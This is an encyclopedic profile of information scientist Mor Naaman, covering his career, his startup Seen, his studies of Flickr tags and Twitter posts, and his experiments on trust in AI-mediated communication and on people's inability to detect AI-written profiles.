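# Mor Naaman: from social media research to AI-mediated communication

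## Education, research posts, a company and Cornell Tech

Mor Naaman is a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. He studies how people communicate through digital systems and how those systems affect what they write and believe. In the first part of his career he studied photo collections, tags and short public posts on sites such as Twitter. Since the late 2010s he has mainly studied messages that software helps to write. He asks whether readers trust these messages and whether the people who write them shift towards opinions the software suggested.

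Computer-mediated communication is communication between people through a digital system, such as email or a social network. In this older picture, the system is mostly a channel for messages that people write. In AI-mediated communication (AI-MC), software modifies, augments or generates messages on a person's behalf, as when an email program offers a ready-made reply. Most current tools of this kind use a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage and can therefore continue it.

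Naaman's early papers are mostly observational, while the later work on AI-MC relies heavily on experiments. An observational study looks at what people did on a platform without assigning them to conditions. It can include a great many people, but if the users of a feature also write differently from everyone else, the study alone cannot show whether the feature is the reason. A randomized experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition. Many experimenters also preregister their studies, which means they record their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that readers can see if they later switched to an analysis that gave a nicer result.

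### Tel Aviv, Stanford, Yahoo and Rutgers

Naaman, who played professional basketball in Israel between 1993 and 1998, took his undergraduate degree at Tel Aviv University. He completed a doctorate in computer science at Stanford University in 2005, with Héctor García-Molina as his adviser. At Stanford, Naaman was already working on digital photographs tagged with the location where they were taken.

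From 2005 to 2008 he worked at Yahoo! Research Berkeley, where he led a research team and worked on tagging and classifying photos automatically. He also contributed to Fire Eagle, a now-closed Yahoo service for sharing one's location.

In 2008 he became an assistant professor in the School of Communication and Information at Rutgers University in New Jersey, where he was a computer scientist working alongside communication scholars. During this period he wrote his best-known paper on Twitter with Jeffrey Boase and Chih-Hui Lai. He also won a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. American Technion Society's *Mor Naaman* lists the award without a year, but the foundation reserves it for junior faculty without tenure, which puts it in the Rutgers period.

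### The Jacobs Institute and the Connective Media degree

Naaman moved to Cornell Tech in 2013, when the campus was teaching its first fall class in space Google had donated in its Chelsea building. On 19 December 2011, Mayor Michael Bloomberg had announced that Cornell and the Technion, an Israeli technical university, had won New York City's competition for a new graduate school of applied science. The city contributed $100 million and an 11-acre site on Roosevelt Island, in the East River, according to Physics Today's *New York City seeds tech campus* (2012), and Cornell took responsibility for raising the rest of the money.

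Cornell owns and operates the campus, but it runs the Joan and Irwin Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute there jointly with the Technion. The institute is named after Irwin Jacobs, a founder of the chip company Qualcomm, and Joan Klein Jacobs, both Cornell graduates, who gave $133 million to create it in 2013. Professors from both universities teach there. Under the plan that Physics Today described, every professor would hold tenure in an ordinary department at Cornell or the Technion rather than at the institute, and some would divide their time between their home university and New York. The first two directors, Craig Gotsman and Adam Shwartz, were Technion professors. Ron Brachman, an artificial intelligence researcher who had worked at Bell Labs and Yahoo, took over in 2016, and Israel Cidon, a former Technion dean, succeeded him in 2023, as the American Technion Society's *From Silicon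 Valley Smarts to Cornell Tech* (2023) reports.

The campus planners wanted "hubs" instead of the departments that most universities have. Each hub would bring together people from several disciplines around an industry that New York already had. The first three were Connective Media, Healthier Life and the Built Environment. Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of the campus, said in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Tech Campus* (2012) that hubs would have "very short lifetimes measured in years".

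Shwartz, writing as the institute's director in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Driving the Digital Transformation*, also described its Runway programme, which gave recent PhDs, six in the first group, a year to build a business on their research. A company that came out of the programme would receive an exclusive licence to the technology, and the institute would take a stake in return. Universities usually negotiate such licences case by case, which can take longer than a young company can wait.

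Connective Media was the institute's first degree. Cornell NYC Tech (2013), as the campus then called itself, launched it on 1 October with Bloomberg in attendance. Graduates of the two-year Master of Science in Information Systems, with a specialization in Connective Media, would receive degrees from both Cornell and the Technion. The planners wanted graduates to have the technical skill of a software engineer or data scientist and to know the media business as well as a product manager or an editor. Students would take courses in technology and social science and spend a semester on an industry project. Hearst, Medium, Facebook, Betaworks, Tumblr, WordPress and The New York Times agreed to advise on the curriculum in the year before teaching began. Companies in the field were then to supply projects and mentors. The first class was to start in the fall of 2014.

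In 2013 the organisers discussed the hub almost entirely in terms of jobs and new companies. The emphasis was different when the hub's researchers gave a public webinar during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Naaman's own research had shifted in the same direction. The American Technion Society's notice, *Live From Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute Webinar*, lists Naaman speaking on how to make the supply of information more trustworthy, alongside a colleague who works on the digital security of domestic violence victims and a doctoral student who detects manipulated images.

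The Connective Media hub was planned well before Cornell hired Naaman, though some biographies call him its founder. Technion's December 2011 announcement of the winning bid lists it as one of the three hubs. Two months later Jeff Hancock, who chaired Cornell's information science department and would later work with Naaman on AI-MC, told The Cornell Daily Sun that the hub would combine a technical core of computer science, electrical engineering and information science with communication, sociology and psychology. Huttenlocher "helped develop" the general idea of hubs, according to Technion's *Mayor Bloomberg Announces Technology Expert and Cornell Professor Daniel P. Huttenlocher*.

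Naaman first ran the hub. The American Technion Society's notice calls him its founding director, which fits the dates. Cornell NYC Tech's announcement of the degree also describes him as the hub's first full-time professor. Two weeks later, Zimmer (2013), in *Cornell NYC's 'Rock Star' Hires Bridge Gap Between Academia, Tech Startups*, described him as the first hire of the whole Jacobs Institute. That may also be true, since the institute had no earlier degree programme to hire for, but the employer's narrower wording is safer.

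### Mahaya and Seen

Naaman already had a company running when he came to Cornell Tech. In 2008, Yahoo had hired product developer Tarikh Korula's firm to build a mobile photo and geotagging product with Naaman's team. Korula and Naaman later founded Mahaya, a startup whose product was called Seen, a name the company eventually took as well. According to the company's own profile on the recruiting site Hired, Korula was chief executive and led the product, while Naaman was chief scientist.

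Seen tracked public events, from the Electric Zoo music festival to protests in Turkey, and collected the best social media posts about each one on a page. Thousands of people post about such events across several sites, but much of what they post is repetitive or irrelevant, and within days it is hard to find. Eha (2013), in *New York Times to Invest in Startups Through Its Own Incubator*, compared the page's layout to a cross between a Tumblr photo feed and a magazine spread. The page kept updating during the event and stayed up afterwards as an archive.

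Naaman was responsible for the hard part, which was the selection. He called the ranking algorithm AttentionRank, and the company later renamed it SeenRank. Both names allude to PageRank, the method that made Google's name, which judges a web page largely by the links to it from other pages. Seen's founders wanted to do something similar with the reactions of a crowd. Harvey (2013), in *Apps make sense of social media 'noise'*, reports Naaman's account that the algorithm could reduce some 20,000 tweets from a performance or festival to something a person could read. By December 2013 the company had indexed 2,500 events. These are a founder's figures from a press presentation, and they measure how much Seen processed, not how well it chose.

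In 2013 the New York Times's startup incubator, timeSpace, picked Mahaya and two other companies from about 500 applicants and gave them desks among the newspaper's staff for four months. In September the Times Company said it would invest in all three on the same terms, though it was still debating the amount.

Cornell Tech agreed that Naaman would split his first year evenly between teaching and building up the company Seen. The campus presented this arrangement as a selling point, and Huttenlocher said in a statement that Zimmer quoted that it was looking for strong academics with "entrepreneurial experience and spirit".

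The two halves of the job overlapped a good deal. Naaman also directed what was then the Social Media Information Lab at Cornell Tech, and at the December 2013 presentation he showed two of the university's projects. CityBeat collected posts with location data from Twitter and Instagram, and check-ins from Foursquare, an app people use to share where they are. It was meant to detect events in New York as they happened and suggest eyewitnesses for reporters to call. Journalists at The New York Times and The New York World were testing it. ParkBeat, still in early design, would use the same sort of data to help the city's parks department decide where to send its crews, for instance to a playground slide full of snow.

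Seen's paying customers included the concert promoter The Bowery Presents and the Governors Ball Music Festival. In late October 2014 it raised $1.25 million from Horizons Ventures and KEC Ventures. According to Xconomy's *Seen.co Garners $1,250,000 Seed Round* (2014), the company planned to use the money to cover more stories, hire engineers and sell to the live-events business. International Business Times also lists the investor David Tisch among the backers and reports that the team had raised $4.62 million for the company. That total is hard to reconcile with Xconomy's description of the round as seed funding, which is normally the first money a startup takes from outside investors.

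Within five months the team was working on a different product. In March 2015 people were excited about Meerkat, an app for broadcasting live video to one's Twitter followers, but its videos disappeared when the broadcast ended. Seen's developers wrote a small add-on to save them. As Entrepreneur's *Archive Your Live Streamed Meerkat Videos on YouTube With #Katch* describes, a user put the hashtag #Katch in the post announcing a broadcast, and the software saved the video to YouTube and replied with a link. The five-person team then dropped its earlier product and turned Katch into a place where broadcasters could keep and show their videos.

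By March 2016 Katch had more than a million monthly users. It had no revenue because it carried no advertising and charged no fee, but it had to pay for the servers that stored the videos. A funding round that the owners thought they had nearly closed fell through, and Katch shut down on 4 May 2016. Users could move their videos to YouTube or download them until 2 May. Gesenhues's *Katch pulls the plug on its live video sharing & storage platform* reported that the company would then delete everything it still held.

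How long Naaman stayed involved with Katch is unclear. Korula spoke for the company in public, both at its launch and at its closing. Naaman's later biography at the American Technion Society describes him as a "former startup co-founder" who advises other startups.

### Teaching, titles and honours

After Seen, Naaman's public work outside the laboratory shifted from packaging what people post to examining how far to rely on it. He is the lead organizer of Tech, Media and Democracy, a course that Cornell Tech shares with five other New York institutions: Columbia, the City University of New York, New York University, The New School and Pratt Institute. Students learn journalistic and computational methods together and apply them to misinformation, the protection of journalists, how news organisations earn money, and software for reporters. The course was running by 2018, when Naaman was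 also a general chair of the conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing, one of the main meetings in his field.

He is now the Don and Mibs Follett Professor of Information Science, an endowed chair, and directs the Social Technologies Lab. His biographies differ on his administrative title. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Mor Naaman* lists him as associate dean for technical programs, while Tech Policy Press' *Mor Naaman* and a speaker listing at Yale list him as associate dean for faculty affairs. None of the three is dated, but the Knight text is probably the oldest, because it alone omits the Follett chair and it describes an "increasing" focus on AI-mediated communication, which the other two call a special focus. Faculty affairs is therefore most likely his current post and technical programs an earlier one.

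In December 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, named him one of that year's 61 Distinguished Members. The ACM gives this grade to experienced members who have made a significant contribution to the field.

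## Studies of photos, tags and tweets

Naaman's doctoral research at Stanford was about organizing photo collections by time and place. Digital cameras had made it easy to take thousands of pictures, but software was poor at recognizing what was in them. It could read the time that a camera stored with each picture and, where available, the coordinates. Forty pictures from one park on one afternoon probably belong to a single outing, and software can group them without recognizing what they show. In 2004 Naaman, Yee Jiun Song, Andreas Paepcke and García-Molina published *Automatically Generating Metadata for Digital Photographs with Geographic Coordinates*, on using a picture's location to produce descriptive information that its owner would otherwise have to type.

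At Yahoo, his research moved from personal albums to Flickr, the company's photo-sharing site. Flickr users could tag a picture with any short keywords they liked, and many also recorded where they had taken it.

### Why people tag

A tag's meaning varies between sites, depending on who can add it and why. Marlow and Naaman, with Marc Davis and danah boyd, sorted tagging systems by their design and taggers by their incentives in *HT06, Tagging Paper, Taxonomy* (2006). On Flickr, the owner of a photo decided who could tag it, the site suggested no tags, and each tag counted once per photo, so a tag was usually one photographer's word for their own picture. On del.icio.us, a site for sharing bookmarks, anyone could tag any web page, and the site suggested tags and counted how many people had chosen each one. If fifty people tagged a page "recipe" there, that was something like a vote, although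 the suggestions may have inflated the count.

The main incentives on the list were finding things again later, contributing to a shared collection and attracting attention. The last mattered on early Flickr because full-text search was unreliable and tags were an important way for other users to find a picture.

The same paper included a small study of Flickr data, in which users linked as contacts had more tags in common, on average, than users who were not. Friends may have picked up each other's vocabulary, but Schifanella and colleagues pointed out in *Folks in Folksonomies* that the 2006 analysis did not check for biases or other correlations that could produce the same result. For example, two people who each use thousands of tags will share many of them simply because they use so many, and very active users probably also have more contacts.

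In 2007, Morgan Ames and Naaman interviewed people about their tagging. They classified the motives by the tag's intended audience and by its purpose. The table follows the description of their scheme in *Why Do People Tag?*, a later survey article that built on the interviews.

| Audience | To organize | To communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Finding the picture again | Noting who is in it or where it was taken |
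| Family and friends | Helping them find it | Adding names, places, nicknames and inside jokes |
| The public | Letting strangers find it | Showing off skill, getting attention, gaining a reputation |

Interviews like these can reveal motives that tag logs don't record, but they can't establish how common each motive is. Nov and Ye (2007), in *Why People Tag?*, therefore based a questionnaire on the three audiences. For the version in *Why Do People Tag?*, the researchers invited 1,467 Flickr users, received 251 valid responses, and compared the answers with the number of different tags each person had used. Respondents rated the public motive highest. People who rated the public or personal motives highly tended to use more tags, as did people with more contacts. The family-and-friends motive had no significant relationship with tagging, perhaps because a caption or an email serves that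 purpose just as well.

The survey article advises site managers to encourage users to add contacts, on the stated assumption that the correlations are causal. But causation could run the other way, since people who tag a lot are easier to find and may gain contacts as a result. The survey also left out people who never tag, so it provides little evidence about what would get them to start.

### Telling a place from an event

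In *Towards Extracting Flickr Tag Semantics*, Rattenbury, Good and Naaman (2007) tried to identify which tags refer to places and which to events, using only when and where people used them. They defined an event tag, such as "WWW2007" (a conference), as one whose uses should form a significant pattern in time. A place tag, such as "Bay Bridge", is one whose uses should form a significant pattern in space.

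The obvious method is to look for a burst of use. Rattenbury and colleagues tested two existing burst detectors, one from research on search-engine logs and the other from epidemiology, where it helps to spot disease outbreaks. Both can find a burst, but neither checks that there is only one. This causes problems with sparse data and with tags like "Hardly Strictly Bluegrass", a San Francisco music festival whose photos come in several clumps.

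Their own method, Scale-structure Identification, has three steps:

1. Group the tag's uses into clusters that lie close together in time, and repeat this at several scales, from fine to coarse. For places, do the same with distance.
2. At each scale, calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the uses are spread over the clusters. If *p* is the share of uses in one cluster, the entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all clusters. It is zero when every use falls in one cluster, and it rises as the uses scatter.
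3. Add up the entropies from all the scales. A low total in time points to an event, and a low total in space points to a place.

In this invented example, people use two tags 16 times each over 16 weeks. They use "streetfair" eight times on a Saturday and eight times the next day, and "coffee" once a week. For simplicity, the example groups the uses by calendar day, week and four-week block instead of running a clustering algorithm.

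| Scale | "streetfair" clusters | Entropy | "coffee" clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2 clusters of 8 | 1 | 16 clusters of 1 | 4 |
| Week | 1 cluster of 16 | 0 | 16 clusters of 1 | 4 |
| Four weeks | 1 cluster of 16 | 0 | 4 clusters of 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **10** |

The software labels "streetfair" as an event and "coffee" as a non-event at any cut-off between 1 and 10. The fair looks like two separate events at the scale of a day, but coarser scales show it as one. Similarly, the bluegrass festival forms several spatial clusters at the scale of a neighbourhood but a single strong one at the scale of the city. For recurring events, the method treats time as a circle, so the same season in different years falls at the same point.

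Rattenbury and colleagues tested the method on 49,896 photos from the San Francisco Bay Area. These had 803 tags that were used at least 25 times in total and by at least two people. A human judge looked at photos and captions for each tag and decided whether it named a place or an event. The researchers then measured precision (the share of tags labeled as events that really were events) and recall (the share of real event tags that the software found). The new method clearly beat both burst detectors on the three scores they calculated from these measures.

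Most of its mistakes with places came from too little data. It labelled "drunk" and "sail" as places, and missed "UCSF" and "Mission District". It also failed to label "thanksgiving" and "October" as events. October counted as an event because the definition required only a pattern in time.

Rattenbury and colleagues also noted that the tag "carnival" may behave like an event around Rio de Janeiro but not elsewhere, so a worldwide version of their method would need to handle regions separately. Other researchers soon tried to extend the approach from the Bay Area to the whole world. *Not All Tags Are Created Equal*, which described this effort, reported that Flickr had about 100 million photos with coordinates by February 2009.

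### Meformers and informers

Unlike photos and tags, Twitter posts often did not describe anything in particular. While at Rutgers, Naaman worked with Boase and Lai to find out what people were posting. *Is it Really About Me?* (Naaman, Boase and Lai, 2010) coined the term "social awareness streams" for Twitter, Facebook's news feed and similar services. These streams differ from other communication in that posts are short and public or partly public, and people mostly read posts from accounts they have chosen to connect with.

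The researchers collected 125,593 user IDs from Twitter's public timeline, a page that displayed a selection of public posts. They drew accounts at random from those with at least ten friends, ten followers and ten posts, then read the profiles and removed companies and people who were only promoting a business. That left 911 personal accounts, from which they picked 350 at random. In April 2009 they downloaded these users' recent posts and took ten from each, leaving out replies. A few users had fewer than ten, so the total was 3,379 posts.

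They developed their categories by reading two batches of 200 other posts. The final nine included information sharing, opinions and complaints, random thoughts, and "me now", which covers posts such as "tired and upset". Two of the eight coders labelled each post. If they disagreed, the researchers kept both labels, because a post of 140 characters rarely has enough context to settle the disagreement. A post therefore counted as "me now" if either coder chose that label, which raises the figures a little.

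On average, 41% of a user's posts were "me now". Information sharing accounted for 22% of all posts. The researchers then sorted the users into two groups by the mix of posts they wrote, using a statistical procedure to choose the number of groups. They called the larger group, 80% of users, "meformers" and the other 20% "informers".

Rutgers University announced the finding under the title *For most, 'It's all about me'*. The 80% is a share of users, not posts. Even among meformers, "me now" posts made up only 48% of the total, while informers devoted 53% of their posts to sharing information. Two groups were the best statistical summary of the sample, but that doesn't show that people on Twitter come in two kinds. Ten posts are also little evidence for classifying any one person. The researchers put the margin of error at 20% for a typical user and considered that good enough for identifying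 trends.

Informers had more followers than meformers (a median of 112 against 42) and mentioned other users more often. Naaman and colleagues offered three possible explanations: informative posts may attract followers, people who want an audience may both share information and work harder at being social, or having more followers may prompt people to post more useful things. They suggested tracking users over time to find out.

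### Separating events from chatter

If most posts are about the poster's own day, it is hard to find the ones about a fire or a parade. Volume alone doesn't reliably identify them, because thousands of people may suddenly post with a hashtag like #thingsparentssay, a joke that refers to nothing outside Twitter, and cause a spike much like one from a real event. Becker, Naaman and Gravano (2011) built software to tell the two apart as posts came in, which they described in *Beyond Trending Topics*. They defined an event as a real-world occurrence with a time period and a substantial volume of posts about it during that period.

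The software first compares each new post with the existing clusters of posts, according to the words they share. It adds the post to the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is similar enough. It then calculates four groups of features for each cluster:

- **Timing.** For each frequent word, the software takes the share of this hour's posts that contain it and measures how far that is above the average for earlier hours, in standard deviations. It also checks whether use of the word has grown exponentially over the previous 72 hours.
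- **Social behaviour.** It counts retweets, replies and mentions. A cluster consisting mostly of retweets of one celebrity is probably not about an event.
- **Topic.** It measures how similar the posts are. Posts about a television interview with President Obama share several words, while posts containing "sleep" may have nothing else in common.
- **Twitter habits.** It looks at hashtags, especially those that run several words together, like #BadWrestlingNames, because these usually mark a joke or game. Splitting them with a dictionary worked badly, so the researchers used a trick: if some users consistently capitalize more than one letter in a tag, it probably contains more than one word.

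A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, combines all of this into a probability that the cluster concerns a real event.

Becker and colleagues used more than 2.6 million posts from February 2010 by people who gave their location as New York City. They trained the classifier on 374 hand-labelled clusters from the first half of the month and tested it on clusters from the second half. On 100 randomly chosen test clusters, it got an F1 score of 0.837, against 0.702 for a classifier that used only the text. F1 combines precision and recall in one number with a maximum of 1, and the researchers averaged it over events and non-events so that the much more common non-events would not dominate the score. The text-only classifier correctly identified only 25% of the event clusters. The new classifier also put more real events in its hourly top 20 than a method that picked the fastest-growing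 clusters.

The F1 score probably overstates the software's accuracy somewhat. Becker and colleagues left out test clusters on which the two human labellers disagreed, according to their longer technical report, and those were presumably the hard ones. The software also ignored clusters of 100 posts or fewer. The definition of an event includes high-school homecoming games, but few of those would have produced more than 100 posts in 2010.

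The most common mistake involved job advertisements that companies posted with the same wording from several accounts. The researchers suspected that the cause was their training set, which came entirely from the fastest-growing clusters and so contained few examples of such slow, steady spam.

Naaman worked on the problem for several years, and Seen was a commercial attempt to solve part of it. After he moved to Cornell Tech, *Effective Event Identification in Social Media*, by Psallidas, Becker and colleagues, addressed both events known in advance and unknown ones. In February 2016 he gave a talk called *The Past and Future of Systems for Current Events* at a conference in San Francisco. Twitter's engineers later built a live system, described in *Real-time Event Detection on Social Data Streams* by Fedoryszak, Frederick and colleagues. It represents an event as a series of clusters of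 trending names and terms, so that the event can change as the story develops.

### Early users, causes and readers

Data of this kind has an advantage over surveys and laboratory tasks because people produced it for their own reasons, as when they tagged a photo "Mission District", and not for a researcher. For tools that sort photos or find events, people's reasons for posting hardly matter as long as the patterns hold.

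Claims about people depend heavily on who was on the site and what the site was like. Twitter had "millions" of registered users in September 2009, a few months after Naaman, Boase and Lai took their sample, and nearly 200 million by January 2011. The 80% figure therefore applies to active, personal, public accounts from before most of that growth. Those users also saw every post from the accounts they followed, newest first. People who joined later, or whose feeds were ranked by an algorithm, might well post differently.

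Causes are even harder to establish. In the 2009 sample, 51% of posts from mobile phones were "me now", compared with 37% of other posts. Having a phone in hand may prompt people to report what they are doing, or people who like to report what they are doing may post more from phones. Following the same users over time, as the researchers proposed for informers, would show which change came first. Ruling out a third factor that changed both, such as a new job, would take a randomized experiment, which an outsider downloading posts from Twitter cannot run.

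Readers are almost entirely missing from these studies. A retweet shows that someone passed a message on, but not whether they believed it, doubted it or thought it was funny. Most people who read a post leave no public trace. Naaman and his colleagues could therefore measure what people wrote and how far it spread, but not whether anyone trusted it.

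## Experiments on trust when AI may have written the text

In 2017 Naaman, Xiao Ma, Jeff Hancock and Kenneth Lim Mingjie asked readers directly whom they would trust on Airbnb, a site where people rent out rooms and homes to strangers. Ma, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, was the lead author. In his 2023 talk *My AI must have been broken*, Naaman put the study under the heading "A short origin story, ~2017" before turning to AI.

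The study did not involve AI. Morris (2017), in *Hospitable language inspires trust in Airbnb customers*, quoted Naaman as saying he was interested in how trust forms online because it would make the next generation of sharing services possible. Airbnb was a convenient case because its data were public. In October 2019 Naaman gave a talk that combined work on trust in news with work on messages written with AI, and concluded that the findings pointed to "a bleak future of trust in our society". Both statements concern online trust, but he doesn't explain in either why he moved from studying hosts' own words to studying words written by software.

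### What made Airbnb hosts seem trustworthy

In *Self-disclosure and perceived trustworthiness of Airbnb host profiles*, Ma, Hancock and colleagues (2017) sorted what 1,200 hosts wrote about themselves into eight topics, including work or education, travel, personality and hospitality. Raters then read the profiles and scored how capable, well-meaning and honest each host seemed.

People put more trust in hosts with longer profiles. Hospitality, as in "We look forward to hosting you", was the most effective topic, ahead of the life motto that Airbnb suggested hosts include. The trust score also predicted which host people would choose, especially when profiles were short. Signalling theory holds that people should rely on claims that are hard to fake, so it doesn't obviously predict the success of a friendly sentence that anyone can type. Ma explained that a show of hospitality bears directly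 on what the guest is paying for.

People can also seem trustworthy without being so. In *A Computational Approach to Perceived Trustworthiness of Airbnb Host Profiles*, Ma, Neeraj and Naaman (2017) enlarged the dataset to 4,180 profiles and found that words about work raised trust in the shorter ones. But Hancock and Catalina Toma had earlier found that online daters used more such words when their photos were less accurate.

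Hancock, a former Cornell communication professor who had moved to Stanford, brought to the collaboration his research on lies in dating profiles and résumés. He had published with Ma and Naaman in 2016 on anonymity and self-disclosure. With Toma and Nicole Ellison, he had proposed that people read an online profile as a kind of promise, and that if they expect to meet its owner, they forgive small exaggerations but not large ones. It is less clear how they should treat such a promise when a program wrote it for the host.

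### The definition of AI-mediated communication

In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Karen Levy, an information scientist at Cornell, set the scope of the new subject. They defined it as communication between people in which software works on messages on behalf of one person, to achieve that person's goals.

The definition covers a reply that Gmail suggests and the user sends, because it reaches the other person under the user's name. It doesn't cover asking a voice assistant for the weather, since the assistant represents nobody. The researchers also excluded software that ranks a news feed or filters email, because it affects communication only indirectly and they thought a definition covering every such algorithm would be too broad to guide research.

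They listed five dimensions on which these systems differ. The last column applies them to the Gmail example.

| Dimension | What varies | A suggested email reply |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | How much of the message the AI changes | A whole short message |
| Media type | Text, audio or video | Text |
| Optimization goal | What the AI tries to achieve, such as making the sender seem attractive or trustworthy | Answering quickly |
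| Autonomy | How far the AI acts without supervision | Low, since the sender picks, edits or ignores the suggestion |
| Role orientation | Whether the AI serves the sender or the receiver | The sender |

Hancock and colleagues also discussed a sixth, synchronicity, meaning whether the AI works during a live exchange, as a video filter does, or on messages that people read later.

Existing theories did not clearly predict how computer-written profiles would affect trust. Readers might believe such a profile more, because a machine seems objective and the profile's owner has less control over the wording, or they might suspect manipulation.

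### The Replicant effect

Naaman's group had already begun experiments before the definition appeared. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), which has the same main title as the paper containing the definition, described three experiments with Airbnb profiles. Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, led the work. People had written every profile, and the researchers changed only what participants believed about who or what had written them. Any difference in trust therefore had to come from that belief and not from the quality of machine writing in 2019.

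Participants rated three statements about each host from 0 to 100: that the host keeps a clean and safe home, will care about the guest's needs, and will not harm, overcharge or scam the guest. The host's trust score was the average of the three ratings.

The first experiment used ten profiles, five that had scored very high in the 2017 study and five that had scored very low. The researchers told one group that the hosts had written the profiles, and told the other that an AI system had written them all. The second group also watched a ten-second video of an invented system turning a Facebook page into an Airbnb profile. After the researchers removed careless responses, 389 participants remained. Both groups gave an average score of 66.64.

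In the second experiment, 197 participants (again after exclusions) saw the same ten profiles, but the researchers told them that AI had written some and hosts had written the others. Participants marked each profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated" and then rated the host. Each step towards AI went with a trust score about 2.5 points lower for the five strong profiles and about 0.8 points lower for the weak ones. This is a correlation, however, and raters may have judged a profile to be AI-generated because they disliked the host.

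The third experiment dealt with this problem by assigning participants to conditions at random. The researchers had 80 people rate 100 profiles for how machine-like they seemed, then kept the 15 most machine-like and the 15 most human-like. In the main experiment, each of 208 participants rated five of each kind. A control group believed that hosts had written everything. The other three groups believed that the profiles were mixed. One of them saw no labels, another saw the machine-like profiles labelled as generated, and the last had to guess each profile's origin before rating the host. These are the average trust scores, worked out from the published regression:

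| Condition | Human-like profiles | Machine-like profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (all by hosts) | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| Mixed, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| Mixed, labelled | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| Mixed, participants guess | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

Compared with the control group, the gap shifted against the machine-like profiles by 3.1 points without labels, 4.4 with labels and 5.0 when participants had to guess. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 16.7, so these effects are fairly small. People distrust profiles they think a machine wrote, but only when they believe that human and AI profiles are mixed. Jakesch and colleagues called this pattern the Replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

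Naaman later summed up the finding as "a mere suspicion results in distrust". The group without labels provides the weakest support for this. Its scores for machine-like profiles were less than one point below the control group's, and most of the change in the gap between human-like and machine-like profiles came from higher scores for the human-like ones. The change was statistically significant only in the analysis that allowed for some raters being more trusting than others. There is better evidence that distrust follows when something, such as a label or a question, draws attention to who wrote the text.

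When labels showed who wrote each profile, the gap grew, so uncertainty about authorship probably doesn't explain the distrust. Some participants' comments suggest that they held the use of AI against the host. One called generated profiles "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about. *Human 2.0?*, a later review of research on AI and relationships, similarly attributes much of the negative reaction to the impression that someone has handed over personal effort.

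Dipietro (2019) reported in *AI-generated profiles?* that Jakesch suggested companies put an emblem on all text that AI produces. There may be good reasons to do that, but this experiment doesn't support the hope that disclosure will restore trust. Hosts who carried such a label were trusted less, and hosts with human-like profiles were trusted no more than they were without labels.

### Smart replies in live conversations

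Participants in the Airbnb experiments judged strangers from a few lines of text, without talking to them. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied people in conversation. They looked at smart replies, the short ready-made answers that a messaging program offers, which already made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail in 2017.

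The researchers, who included Naaman, Hancock and Levy, had 219 pairs discuss a policy issue in a custom chat program. They randomly chose, separately for each person, whether the program would offer smart replies from Google's system. Participants could not see whether their partner had them. Afterwards, they estimated how often their partner had used smart replies and rated their partner as a person.

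People who suspected their partner of using more smart replies rated the partner as less cooperative and more dominant, and felt less close to them. Their suspicions matched actual use only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22, so they could judge a partner who typed every word as harshly as one who clicked on suggestions. As in the second Airbnb experiment, the direction of causation is uncertain, because people may have suspected smart replies when their partner seemed cold or distracted.

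Actual use had the opposite effect. The researchers estimated that more use of smart replies made partners seem more cooperative and likeable, with no significant effect on how dominant they seemed. They relied on the random assignment because people who like smart replies may differ in other ways, which would make a simple comparison of heavy and light users misleading. They compared people whose partners had access to suggestions with people whose partners did not, and scaled the difference by how much more the first set of partners used smart replies. This method, known as instrumental variables, works here if access affected the other person only through the messages they received.

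Tone is a likely reason for the better ratings, since Google's suggestions were mostly cheerful. A second experiment tested tone directly by offering 291 pairs positive suggestions, negative suggestions, Google's suggestions or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive or Google suggestions. Conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none.

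The evidence is weaker that this positive tone spreads to what people write themselves. In the first experiment, people whose partners used more smart replies were more positive even in the messages they typed. In the second, the differences between conditions nearly disappeared once the researchers removed the smart replies from the text. The safest conclusion is that sending the suggestions changes the tone of a conversation, while merely seeing them has little effect.

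### Can readers recognize AI text?

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman tested whether people are usually right when they suspect that AI wrote a text. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. AI had written at least half of the texts in each experiment.

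The researchers further trained two OpenAI models on real profiles. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote Airbnb profiles. GPT-3, from 2020, wrote dating profiles and freelancers' professional profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Offering some of them a $3 bonus for getting at least nine out of twelve right made no difference. Neither did telling others after each answer whether they were correct.

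Participants agreed with each other slightly more than they would have by chance, so their errors were not entirely random. Jakesch and colleagues measured features of the texts and checked which were associated with participants judging a text to be AI-written and which with actual AI authorship.

Participants correctly associated nonsense and repetition with AI, and conversational words with people. Grammatical errors misled them. They were 5% more likely to judge a profile with errors to be AI-written, when it was 15% less likely to be. Unusual word pairs and long words also made people suspect AI, though they were more common in human writing. First-person pronouns and mentions of family made a profile seem human, but they were about equally common in human and AI profiles.

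Participants were right 51.7% of the time. A simple rule that called a profile AI-written if at least one in three separate raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, which is better but still poor. False beliefs about which cues signal AI writing seem to explain part of the participants' failure, and the difficulty of telling the texts apart probably explains much of the rest.

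Mistakes that people share are also predictable, and someone could exploit them. For the last three experiments, the researchers generated a large number of profiles with AI and used software trained on the earlier verdicts to keep the 20% most likely to pass as human. Participants judged 65.7% of a sample of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of profiles that people had written. The researchers had selected texts that fitted readers' expectations, without teaching the AI to write better.

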